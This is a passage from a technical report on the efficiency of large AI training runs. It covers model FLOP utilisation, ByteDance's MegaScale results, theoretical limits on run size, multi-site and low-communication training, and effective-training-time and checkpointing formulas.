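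The effect of a damaged link depends on where it is. In *RAPID-LLM*, a paper on a cluster simulator, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain that a slow link can stall a whole pipeline if the traffic between stages has to cross it. If most traffic takes other routes, throughput hardly changes.

GPUs can also sit idle while they wait for training data. In MegaScale, the CPUs prepare the next batch while the GPUs exchange gradients. All eight GPUs in a server need the same data, so a single program reads it for all of them. Remote storage can still cause delays. Lin and colleagues found that slow connections and time-outs held up the start of some steps.

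Even a GPU that never waits can lose speed when limits on power and heat slow its clock, by about a quarter in the H100 test described earlier. Better cooling or a higher power limit can help, but both cost money and use more energy. If only some GPUs slow down, the rest have to wait for these stragglers.

### Gains at ByteDance

MegaScale shows how much an operator can gain by removing several of these losses together. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues reported that it reached an MFU of 55.2% when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation. Megatron-LM, the NVIDIA software they built it on, reached 41.2% with the same batch size. At these rates, processing 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days instead of 2.37.

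They measured the individual improvements on 256 GPUs, adding one after another:

| Change | Gain in MFU (percentage points) | MFU afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 47.7% |
| Calculating attention and the layer's other main part in parallel | 4.6 | 52.3% |
| Limiting attention to nearby tokens | 1.0 | 53.3% |
| Overlapping tensor-parallel exchanges | 2.2 | 55.5% |
| Overlapping pipeline exchanges | 2.5 | 58.0% |
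| Overlapping data-parallel exchanges | 1.5 | 59.5% |
| More efficient kernels | 1.7 | 61.2% |
| Data loading and other fixes | 1.1 | 62.3% |
| Tripling the batch size with a different optimiser | 3.0 | 65.3% |

About half of the 17.6-point gain came from running the same training more efficiently. The other 8.6 points came from changes to the model's design, the optimiser and the batch size, which could affect how well the model learns. In tests with a 13-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues found no such harm. The gain from each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made, because hiding one delay can make another more or less important.

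MFU on ByteDance's larger clusters also varied between identical runs and declined over time. About 0.5% of the machines were substantially slower than the rest. The decline came from irregular software pauses, such as those to free memory, which made some GPUs start the gradient exchange later and later. MFU stabilised after the engineers removed the slow machines and changed the code.

MegaScale-MoE applies similar methods to mixture-of-experts models. Before the improvements, communication took 32% of the training time for one of ByteDance's models. The system keeps the exchanges between experts inside each server and uses pipeline parallelism between servers. It also breaks exchanges into small pieces, so a calculation can start as soon as its first piece of data arrives. This change alone shortened steps by 7% to 13%.

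On 1,440 H800s, the 352-billion-parameter model trained at 1.41 million tokens per second, 1.88 times as fast as with Megatron-LM. ByteDance has since used the system for a months-long run on more than 10,000 GPUs. The comparison used an older version of Megatron-LM, and NVIDIA's 2026 software also overlaps expert exchanges with calculation. The gain might also be smaller on standard H100s, whose faster NVLink leaves less communication to hide.

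### Why faster chips can lower MFU

Suppose a step needs 6 seconds of calculation and 3 seconds of communication, and all the communication happens during the calculation. On chips that calculate three times as fast but have the same network, the calculation takes only 2 seconds. At least 1 second of communication can no longer overlap with it, so the step takes at least 3 seconds. Training is at most twice as fast, and the chips calculate for at most two thirds of the time.

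Jin and colleagues derive a formula for how well a system can hide expert exchanges. For 16-bit numbers, it is:

calculation time / communication time ≈ 1.5 × expert width × bandwidth / peak throughput

Expert width is the size of the expert's inner layer, and bandwidth is in bytes per second. The ratio has to be above 1 for the calculation to last longer than the exchange and fully overlap it. With an expert width of 14,336, a link of 50 gigabytes per second and the H100's peak throughput, the ratio is about 1.09. Doubling the peak throughput without improving the network would reduce it to 0.54. For a model with many small experts, each 1,408 wide, the ratio is only 0.11 on an H100. Real calculations run below peak speed, so the true ratios are higher, but they change with the hardware in the same way.

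Network speed has grown more slowly than compute speed, which also contributed to the drop in MFU from A100s to H100s that Fernandez and colleagues measured. Memory has a similar effect. An A100 can do about 156 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory, compared with about 290 for an H800, so operations that wait for memory take up a larger share of the step on the newer chip.

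Racks such as the NVL72 increase the bandwidth between GPUs that would otherwise be in different servers. The table gives the time NVIDIA measured for sending tokens to 256 experts with a standard all-to-all exchange.

| GPUs sharing the experts | H100 | GB200 in an NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 milliseconds | 0.74 milliseconds |
| 16 | 5.77 milliseconds | 0.74 milliseconds |
| 32 | 8.06 milliseconds | 0.77 milliseconds |
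| 64 | 9.16 milliseconds | 0.93 milliseconds |

On H100s, the exchange time jumps between 8 and 16 GPUs because it has to leave the server. On the GB200, the exchange can stay on NVLink even across 64 GPUs. An operator can therefore free memory on each GPU by spreading the experts over more GPUs, without using the slower network for every layer.

NVIDIA's training tests suggest that this largely prevented the usual drop in MFU. On 256 GPUs with 16-bit numbers, Qwen3-235B trained at 320 teraFLOP/s per H100 and 750 per GB200. These speeds are 32% and 30% of the chips' peaks, so MFU hardly fell even though the GB200's peak throughput is 2.5 times as high. The comparison does not isolate the effect of NVLink, because the GB200 also has more and faster memory. Exchanges between racks still use the slower network, so larger clusters still depend on overlapping them with calculation.

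## Limits on the size of a single training run

Developers who want to train a larger model can train for longer or use more chips. Training runs rarely exceed six months, because newer chips and methods would make the model outdated by the time it came out, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Most of the growth has therefore come from adding chips. In 2017, Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on 8 GPUs in 12 hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B took around two months on about 16,000 GPUs.

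As an operator divides a training step among more chips, each chip's share eventually becomes too small to keep it busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated where this happens for a three-month run. With H100s, utilisation starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the most that 2.5 million of these chips could do in that time at peak throughput. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months. Both results are theoretical, since a direct test would take millions of GPUs.

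### The assumptions

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph represent a language model as a stack of blocks, each with two large matrices. They leave out attention's comparisons between tokens and small operations such as normalisation, which make up little of the arithmetic in very large models. They also assume that a chip reads each matrix from memory only once per multiplication (ideal caching), that all experts receive the same number of tokens, and that no chip fails. These simplifications make the limits look higher than they are.

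The amount of training data follows the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that a fixed compute budget produces the best model when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs 20N tokens, and the formula 6ND, where D is the number of tokens, gives a training compute of 120N² FLOP.

### Why larger models leave less work for each chip

Two dependencies limit how far training can be split across chips. Each training step needs the parameters from the previous step, and each layer needs the output of the previous layer. Chips can work on different micro-batches in different layers at once, but every token has to go through the layers in order.

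Suppose a developer makes a model ten times as large and keeps the batch size the same. The larger model needs ten times as many tokens, and therefore ten times as many steps and 100 times as many FLOP. Finishing the run in three months then takes 100 times as many chips. Each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip gets a tenth as much work per step.

Small pieces of work are inefficient because arithmetic shrinks faster than data movement. When a chip multiplies a d × d block of weights by the data for b tokens, the arithmetic is proportional to d²b. The data the chip exchanges with other chips is proportional to db, and the weights it moves to and from memory are proportional to d². A small d therefore makes the network the bottleneck, and a small b makes memory the bottleneck.

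Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the smallest efficient piece for a whole server of eight H100s, because the links between servers are the tightest constraint:

1. For each block of the model, the server does 6d²b multiply-add operations (2 FLOP each) and receives 8db numbers from other servers.
2. It can do 3.96 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds and receive 2 × 10¹¹ numbers per second. The two tasks take equally long when d is about 26,400.
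3. Its memory can keep up if the server processes at least 591 tokens at a time, so b is 591.
4. With a batch of B tokens and L blocks, the work can fill BN / (4Ld²b) servers.
5. They set B to 4 million and L to 100. The largest model that these servers can train in three months then has about 13 trillion parameters. It would occupy about 310,000 servers, or 2.5 million GPUs, and need 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

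A more detailed simulation, which searches for the best way to divide the work, gives the same figure. Scaling counts as efficient in this simulation until MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The limit for mixture-of-experts models on H100s is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For ordinary models, the limit is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP on A100s and slightly lower on H100s, because arithmetic speed increased more from the A100 to the H100 than memory and network speeds did.

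Utilisation falls gradually beyond this point. While bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation is typically inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, using eight times as many chips would halve utilisation, so training would still be four times as fast.

### The latency limit

Latency sets a harder limit. Every matrix multiplication and every exchange takes a minimum time, however little data it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100, and they allow 9 microseconds in total to include the network. Each block has two matrices and each step has a forward and a backward pass, so:

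shortest possible step = 4 × L × 9 microseconds

In Epoch AI's example, a model with 120 blocks needs at least 4.3 milliseconds per step, so a three-month run has time for about 1.8 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that can be trained in that time has nearly 400 trillion parameters and needs about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. More chips would not raise this limit, because the time per step is already at its minimum.

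Utilisation would start to fall earlier, from about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because the pipeline schedule that finishes a step soonest leaves many chips idle. Current runs are far from either point. Meta's 20-second steps are more than 4,000 times as long as the minimum in this example.

### What would move the limits

Both limits are proportional to the square of B/L, the batch size divided by the number of blocks. They are also proportional to the square of the run's length, so a six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month run. The table shows how some changes would affect where efficient scaling ends for ordinary models without experts. The figures come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, which Epoch AI reran with the batch-size rule of Zhang and colleagues (2024).

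| Assumption | End of efficient scaling (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers, original assumptions | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Faster batch growth, as in Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Still faster batch growth, as in a DeepSeek study | 3 × 10³³ |

Batch size is the most important input and the least certain. Increasing it beyond the critical batch size wastes tokens. The original simulation assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, but DeepSeek's researchers found growth close to the cube root. This faster growth raises the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider "rather optimistic".

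Recent practice suggests that the simple calculation above uses too small a batch, at 4 million tokens. DeepSeek has used about 60 million, and Meta researchers put the critical batch size of recent models in the tens of millions. A batch of 40 million would raise the limit a hundredfold, to 2 × 10³⁰. But in the same formula, splitting the model into 20 experts and using one per token would divide that limit by 20, to 10²⁹. The true limit could easily be ten or a hundred times the headline figure.

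Cutting the number of layers by some factor and making them wider would help as much as enlarging the batch by that factor. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce the model's quality. They took their rule for the number of layers from the models in the Chinchilla study, which did not test whether those models had the best shapes.

Other trends lower the limits. Developers now often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Beam, for example, used 47 tokens per stored parameter. Doubling the ratio would halve the latency limit.

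Cost may limit the size of a training run before bandwidth does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### How the forecast has held up

As of 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years if the compute used kept growing by four to five times a year. That is a 400-fold increase, which would take closer to four years at those rates.

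No known training run has been large enough to test the prediction. As of mid-2026, the largest that Epoch AI listed was xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the predicted limit. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, runs would grow from that size to the limit in a little over two years.

Hardware is getting closer to these limits. The largest data centre at the end of May 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, could do about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at an MFU of 40%, if it did nothing else. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to do over 225 such runs each month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

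Those sites will use newer chips, and the published simulations stop at the H100. Racks that join 72 GPUs by NVLink come closer to the table's case of NVLink speed between all GPUs, so they should raise the limit. Faster arithmetic lowers it unless memory and networks speed up as well. MFU hardly fell between the H100 and the GB200 in NVIDIA's tests, but those tests used 256 GPUs, too few to show which effect is larger for millions of chips.

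Longer runs could also increase training compute. They have provided about a third of its growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*.

Electricity supply may limit a training run at a single site before data movement does. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that by 2030 one campus could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while a network of sites training one model together could support runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

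### Training across buildings

Google trained an early version of Gemini across multiple data centres, according to *Multicluster training*. Each group of 4,096 TPUs held a copy of the model, and the groups exchanged gradients within and between data centres.

Since Llama 4, Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs spread across buildings. The links between buildings are the slowest in the network that Salpekar and colleagues describe. They have reduced capacity and 30 times the delay of links within a rack.

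*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports how Meta's jobs use this kind of network. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings. The slowest 1% of messages take at least 85 microseconds between buildings, compared with 40 within one. Meta describes GPU utilisation in these jobs as high but gives no figure, so the efficiency lost by spreading a job across buildings remains unknown. Meta measured slowdowns on a smaller test cluster and in simulations.

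When a training run spans several buildings, its designers must choose which form of parallelism to use between them. Data parallelism sends the same volume of data between buildings regardless of the number of micro-batches. With pipeline parallelism, every micro-batch has to cross between buildings several times, but the volume does not grow with the number of experts.

Whether data parallelism or pipeline parallelism is faster over a slow connection depends on the model. When Li and colleagues cut the bandwidth between two groups of GPUs to a sixteenth, data parallelism gave a 28% speed-up over pipeline parallelism for an ordinary 17-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s. For a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts on 128 H100s, pipeline parallelism gave a 49% speed-up over data parallelism.

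Distance alone does not slow training much. In a simulation of Meta's 100,000-GPU job, raising the latency between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds (about the time light takes to travel 200 kilometres through fibre) made steps 7% longer with data parallelism between buildings and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism.

Packet loss is more damaging, because the sender learns of it only after a round trip and then has to resend the data. When 0.02% of packets were lost, the same increase in latency made steps 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with pipeline parallelism. Meta observes more than 20 times as much packet loss between regions as within a building.

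Long distances can also reduce usable bandwidth. Some network cards can track only 2 megabytes of data in transit per connection when they spread packets over several routes. If each packet takes 1,000 microseconds to arrive, such a connection carries at most 16 gigabits per second. Operators can open more connections, but these use up capacity in the cards and switches.

Much larger networks may still be practical. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, is technically feasible. Like the limits above, this conclusion rests on calculations that nobody has tested at full scale.

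### Exchanging data less often

All the methods so far combine the gradients in every step. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a Google DeepMind method that does so much less often:

1. Several groups of chips start with the same parameters and train separately on different data for H steps.
2. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved.
3. The system averages these movements, and a second optimiser uses the average as if it were a gradient to update a shared copy of the model.
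4. The groups continue from the shared copy.

This cuts the data sent between groups by a factor of H. But the groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them may give a worse update than the groups would have computed together. The model may then need more tokens, and therefore more arithmetic, to reach the same quality.

In a newer version, the groups also don't wait for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the model into 24 fragments and exchange one per step, so each parameter is synchronised every 24 steps. A central program combines the updates from whichever groups are ready.

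A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight groups averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary data parallelism. These differences are small enough to be noise. The method also matched data parallelism for a 9-billion-parameter model, though with only 141 billion training tokens.

Douillard (2026) estimates that training across eight data centres with Decoupled DiLoCo would need 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for data parallelism. Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

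A system can keep its chips busy and still produce a worse model. In another test, Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPU that ran at different speeds. When all eight groups waited for one another, goodput was 84%. Without waiting, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text and from 37.6 to 25.7 on images. With a short wait that fitted into the time available for communication, goodput stayed at 100% and the scores were 55.3 on text and 37.0 on images.

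The advantage should grow with the size of the cluster, because a failure stops only one group. Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. Goodput was 88% with eight groups and 58% with data parallelism that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. Google's announcement compares the 88% with 27%, the result for data parallelism that could not continue this way. The researchers' real experiments used only thousands of chips.

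*Covenant-72B* (2026) appears to be the largest published test by parameter count, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet. Its method, SparseLoCo, further reduces the volume of data exchanged by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and carrying the rest over to the next exchange.

Splitting training across more groups can reduce a model's quality. In small tests in *SPICE* (2026), SparseLoCo's final prediction error rose as the number of groups increased, from 3.27 to 3.42 for a model with 134 million parameters and from 2.71 to 2.78 for one with 551 million. Douillard and colleagues find that their own method compares better with data parallelism as models grow. But their trillion-token run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total, so it is weak evidence about the largest models.

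Meta's engineers consider only methods that are mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, because they do not want to complicate the work of the teams that develop and debug the models. They plan to consider other methods once those are ready for production.

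## Effective training time and how it is calculated

Besides the delays within each training step, a large job loses time starting up, saving checkpoints, recovering from failures and repeating lost work. The effective training time ratio (ETTR) accounts for these losses, but companies define it differently.

### What ETTR includes

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied two Meta clusters, one with about 16,000 A100s and the other with about 8,000. Their data cover 11 months, 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours. They calculate ETTR for a whole training run, including all its restarts:

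ETTR = productive time / wall-clock time

The clock starts when the job is ready to run, so wall-clock time includes waiting in the queue, both at the beginning and after each interruption. Once the job has its GPUs, Kokolis and colleagues subtract the time it spends on:

- restarting, which includes loading the latest checkpoint
- repeating the work it had done since that checkpoint
- pausing to write new checkpoints

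The rest counts as productive time, even if some GPUs are waiting for a straggler. That waiting lowers MFU instead. The researchers also try to exclude failures caused by users' own code, because they want to measure the cluster's reliability.

Other researchers use the same name for different ratios. *LayerCheck* (2026) divides training time by the sum of training, checkpoint and recovery time, which leaves out queueing. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides by the job's full wall-clock time and includes deliberate restarts, in which engineers change the code or data. These restarts made up 17% of the incidents ByteDance recorded over three months.

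Wan and colleagues at ByteDance report an ETTR of up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Since an average over months can hide short drops, they also calculate ETTR over a sliding one-hour window. The one-hour figure fluctuated more towards the end of the run, when new code for training on long texts failed several times.

### Goodput and ETT%

Google's closest equivalent is goodput, which Google Cloud's *Monitor goodput with the ML Goodput Measurement library* describes as the share of time a job spends on "productive, preserved training progress". Measurement starts when the training program starts, so goodput excludes time in the initial queue, which Google Cloud covers with a separate scheduling figure. The library also subtracts time spent waiting for training data, which Kokolis and colleagues do not list as a loss.

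Runtime goodput, as Wongpanich and colleagues define it, also excludes time spent waiting for replacement servers, because the job does not have all its chips then. Kokolis and colleagues at Meta use "goodput" to mean the productive work that a whole cluster completes per unit of time.

Meta's teams for recommendation models use a measure called effective training time, or ETT%. A Meta post on the blog of PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI training, defines it as the percentage of total time in which a job trains on new data. It exceeded 90% for Meta's offline training (training separate from the live service) by the end of 2025. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, give this formula:

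ETT% = 1 − (time to start + number of failures × time to recover) / wall-clock time

Taken literally, the formula leaves out pauses for routine checkpoints and the final shutdown, although Ding and colleagues include both in their detailed breakdown. In the blog post, time to start is also measured from when the job receives its hardware, while Ding and colleagues measure it from when the user submits the job.

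The 90% figure is hard to compare with figures for language models, because recommendation jobs are often short. Ding and colleagues describe a 151.5-minute job on 128 GPUs in which only 90 minutes went into training on new data. Scheduling, setting up the software and compiling the model (translating its code into efficient GPU programs) took 51 minutes, which was 34% of the job but would be only 0.2% of a three-week run.

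Developers also sometimes report the share of time the chips spent computing, including time spent repeating work. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's chips spent 93.4% of that model's training run on computation, but around 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks. If all steps took equally long, the chips spent about 89% of the run on lasting progress.

To compare the definitions, suppose a run takes 200 hours from submission to completion. It waits 10 hours in the queue at the start and 6 hours for replacement servers after failures. It spends another 8 hours starting up, 6 writing checkpoints and 10 repeating lost work, which leaves 160 hours of lasting progress.

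| Measure | Hours counted as useful | Hours in the denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTR, Kokolis and colleagues | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| ETT%, Ding and colleagues | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| ETT%, PyTorch blog | 160 | 190 | 84% |
| Goodput, Google Cloud | 160 | 190 | 84% |
| Runtime goodput, Wongpanich and colleagues | 160 | 184 | 87% |
| Share of time spent computing, after the initial queue | 170 | 190 | 89% |

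### The ETTR formula

Kokolis and colleagues also estimate what ETTR a job should have, based on how often servers fail. For long jobs with high priority, their formula simplifies to:

ETTR ≈ [1 − N r (u + t/2)] / (1 + w/t)

- N is the number of servers in the job.
- r is the number of failures per server per day.
- u is the time a restart takes.
- t is the time between checkpoints.
- w is the time for which training pauses to write a checkpoint.

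The times have to be in days, because r is a rate per day.

A job on N servers fails N × r times a day, so its mean time to failure (MTTF) is 1/(N × r) days. Each failure loses the restart time, u, plus the work done since the last checkpoint. If failures are equally likely at any moment, this lost work averages half the checkpoint interval, t/2. The numerator is the share of time left after failures. The denominator accounts for checkpoint writing, because the job pauses for w after every t of training.

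The formula holds if the run is long, the job spends little time in the queue, servers fail independently, and the time lost to each failure is much shorter than the MTTF. Kokolis and colleagues compared their approximation with simulations of random failures and found it accurate to within about 5%, even for jobs on 8,000 GPUs.

A longer version of the formula includes time spent queueing. If a long run waits for a time q after every failure, this amounts to dividing the shorter formula's result by 1 + N r q.

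### How often to save a checkpoint

The best interval balances the time spent writing checkpoints against the work repeated after failures. John Young published an approximation for it in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006:

best interval = √(2w / (N r))

At this interval, writing checkpoints and repeating lost work take the same amount of time. Together they take up about √(2 w N r) of the job's time, a share that grows with the square root of the number of servers. The share lost to restarts, N r u, grows in direct proportion to the number of servers. A job on four times as many servers therefore loses about twice the share to checkpoints and repeated work, and four times the share to restarts.

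In smaller jobs, the time taken to save checkpoints matters more than recovery time. *MoFa* (2025) models how ETTR depends on each factor, starting from a job on 32 servers. Making each save take 30 times as long lowers ETTR from 99.5% to 97.5%, while making each recovery take nearly seven times as long lowers it by only about 0.04 percentage points.

Developers use this calculation. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same formula and reports that training used an interval of 48 minutes. That would be the best interval if there were one failure a day and each save paused training for 48 seconds.

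The assumption that a failure wastes half a checkpoint interval of work is only roughly right. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, 23 interrupted runs lost 0.98 hours of work on average, compared with the 1.1 hours the formula would predict from the main stage's 2.2-hour checkpoint interval. But operators who stopped a run on purpose often did so just after a checkpoint and lost only a few minutes, while unexpected failures could waste two to three hours. Kokolis and colleagues also point out that a failure can waste almost a full interval if storage problems cause both failed saves and crashes.

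### A job on 12,000 GPUs

Kokolis and colleagues estimate the ETTR a 12,000-GPU job would have on the larger of the two clusters, where servers failed 6.5 times per thousand server-days. In this example, the job uses 1,500 servers with eight GPUs each, and restarts and checkpoint writes each take 5 minutes.

1. Failures: 1,500 × 0.0065 = 9.75 per day, or one every 148 minutes (about 2.5 hours).
2. Best checkpoint interval: √(2 × 5 × 148) = 38 minutes.
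3. Share of time left after failures: 1 − (5 + 19) / 148 = 0.84.
4. ETTR: 0.84 / (1 + 5/38) = 0.74.

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The restart time is 5 minutes in every row.

| Failures per thousand server-days | Checkpoint write | Wait after each failure | Best interval | ETTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 5 minutes | none | 38 minutes | 0.74 |
| 6.5 | 10 seconds | none | 7 minutes | 0.92 |
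| 2.34 (the smaller cluster's rate) | 5 minutes | none | 64 minutes | 0.84 |
| 1 | 5 minutes | none | 98 minutes | 0.90 |
| 6.5 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 38 minutes | 0.61 |

Kokolis and colleagues conclude that a job of this size can reach an ETTR of 0.9 if checkpoint writes take about ten seconds or the failure rate falls to about 1 per thousand server-days.

The larger cluster's failure rate averaged 6.5 but varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 over the 11 months, partly because of a driver bug and a few servers with faulty network links. With 5-minute writes, the formula gives an ETTR of 0.84 at the lowest rate and 0.57 at the highest. The 0.57 figure is less reliable, because the job would fail every 55 minutes and lose 17 minutes to each failure. A job on 100,000 GPUs would be well outside the formula's range, because it would fail every 18 minutes even at the average rate.

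Operators can lower the failure rate by finding servers that fail repeatedly. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 of these "lemon nodes", partly from how often each had caused jobs to fail. Among jobs on 512 or more GPUs, this helped reduce the share of failed jobs from 14% to 4%.

### Asynchronous checkpoints

In a simple design, training pauses until the whole checkpoint has reached storage. With asynchronous checkpoints, the GPUs copy their data into the server's main memory and then resume training while another process uploads the copy, so w in the formula covers only the copying time.

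The length of the pause still depends on the design. In Meta's first version for recommendation models, the GPUs copied the data piece by piece into a fixed amount of memory and had to wait for the upload to catch up whenever that memory was full. A newer version makes one large copy, which uses more memory but removes the wait for the upload. Ding and colleagues report that asynchronous saving and the new copying method together cut checkpoint pauses by 77% across the fleet.

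ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint after every step. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues measured pauses of 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, compared with about 7 to 13 seconds for Megatron-LM's ordinary method. Each GPU also sends a copy to a server outside its parallel groups. The job can therefore restart from memory even if engineers remove a whole group of servers because one is faulty.

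The formula can overestimate the benefit of asynchronous checkpoints, because if a failure destroys the copy in memory before the upload finishes, the job has to return to an older checkpoint. In the example with 10-second pauses, if uploads take 5 minutes and every failure destroys the copy in memory, the job repeats about 5 more minutes of work per failure, and ETTR is 0.89 instead of 0.92. Kokolis and colleagues note that they designed their formula for checkpoints that block training.

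Once pauses are short, restarts become the largest single loss. In the same example, restarts take 3.4% of the time, while checkpoint writing and repeated work take about 2.4% each. Even if checkpoints took no time, ETTR could not exceed 0.97 unless restarts became faster or failures rarer. Faster recovery raised the goodput of Google's largest training job from 85% to 97%, according to *Gemini* (2023).

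Ding and colleagues also found that shortening recovery saved the most time. They tested six recommendation models on 8 to 256 GPUs and deliberately stopped each job twice. Their improvements raised ETT% by 15.5 percentage points on average. Shorter recovery accounted for 58% of the time saved, and shorter checkpoint pauses for 11%. They ran each configuration only once, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

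### How the formula compares with real jobs

Kokolis and colleagues compared their predictions with real runs that had the highest priority and at least 48 hours of training time. The two agreed fairly well, though ETTR was usually somewhat lower in the real runs because the researchers treated every job that did not finish normally as a hardware or system failure. Runs on more than 1,024 GPUs of the larger cluster had a higher ETTR than predicted, since they spent less time in the queue than the average job. Runs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs had an average ETTR of about 0.9.

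But the ETTR of the real runs was partly an estimate. Meta could not reliably track checkpoint and restart times across its clusters, so the researchers assumed 5 minutes for each, based on their experience with other teams. They also assumed every job used the best checkpoint interval. The comparison therefore tests how the formula treats failures and queueing, but not how it treats checkpoint and restart times. If writing a checkpoint actually took 10 minutes, both the predictions and the "real" values would be too high.

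The assumed interval is at least plausible for large jobs. Kokolis and colleagues found that large jobs typically saved a checkpoint every hour, and the formula gives a best interval of 66 minutes for a 4,096-GPU job whose checkpoints take 5 minutes to write.

The 504-GPU job also provides some outside support for the failure rate on Meta's larger cluster, which was 6.5 per thousand server-days. The job's mean time between failures was 56.2 hours, which is 6.8 failures per thousand server-days with eight GPUs per server.

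ByteDance's large job reached an ETTR of 97%, much better than 0.74. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents, including deliberate restarts, for that job. This is about two a day, or 1.6 per thousand server-days. At that rate, an ETTR of 97% means the job lost a little over 20 minutes per incident on average. It therefore benefited from less frequent interruptions as well as fast checkpoints.

### Combining ETTR and MFU

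A run's overall utilisation is its ETTR multiplied by its MFU during training, as in the formula for useful compute above. If the 12,000-GPU job had an MFU of 40% while training, its overall utilisation would be 30% with 5-minute checkpoint writes and 37% with 10-second writes.

Multiplying MFU by ETTR gives overall utilisation only if the MFU does not already include the losses that ETTR measures. In the 200-hour run above, suppose MFU is 40% whenever the job is training, including when it repeats lost work. Overall utilisation is then 32%. However, a developer could correctly publish several different MFU figures for the same run, and each would need a different correction.

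| How the developer averages MFU | Published MFU | Multiply by | Overall utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| over training time only | 40% | 160/200, the ETTR | 32% |
| over all 200 hours, with repeated work | 34% | 160/170, the share of training that lasted | 32% |
| over all 200 hours, without repeated work | 32% | nothing | 32% |

Multiplying the 32% in the last row by the ETTR of 80% would give 26%. An estimate of the run's training compute based on that figure would be a fifth too low.

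Some published MFU figures include losses from failures and checkpoint pauses. *FFTrainer* (2025), which presents a system for fast recovery, uses the drop in MFU at different failure rates to measure the efficiency lost to failures. When Wan and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every step with Megatron-LM's ordinary method, MFU fell to about 40% of its normal level. Combining such an MFU figure with an ETTR that subtracts the same pauses would count them twice.

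The opposite mistake is to multiply ETTR by an MFU measured over only the best part of a run, which overstates utilisation. For Reflection's Beam model, multiplying the steady-state MFU by the share of time spent on steps whose progress was kept gives 16%, but overall utilisation was 13%.

Some changes lower ETTR but still make a run more productive. During the two ByteDance jobs, engineers repeatedly interrupted training to install faster code. By the end, MFU was 1.25 times its initial level in one job and 1.58 times in the other, while the interruptions barely reduced ETTR. Google's system for Gemini 2.5 instead accepts lower speed to avoid long interruptions. When some chips fail, it continues training on the remaining chips at about 97% of normal speed rather than waiting ten minutes or more for replacements. This keeps ETTR high but lowers MFU if the calculation still includes the missing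 chips.

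## Failures and recovery in runs of 16,000 to 100,000 GPUs

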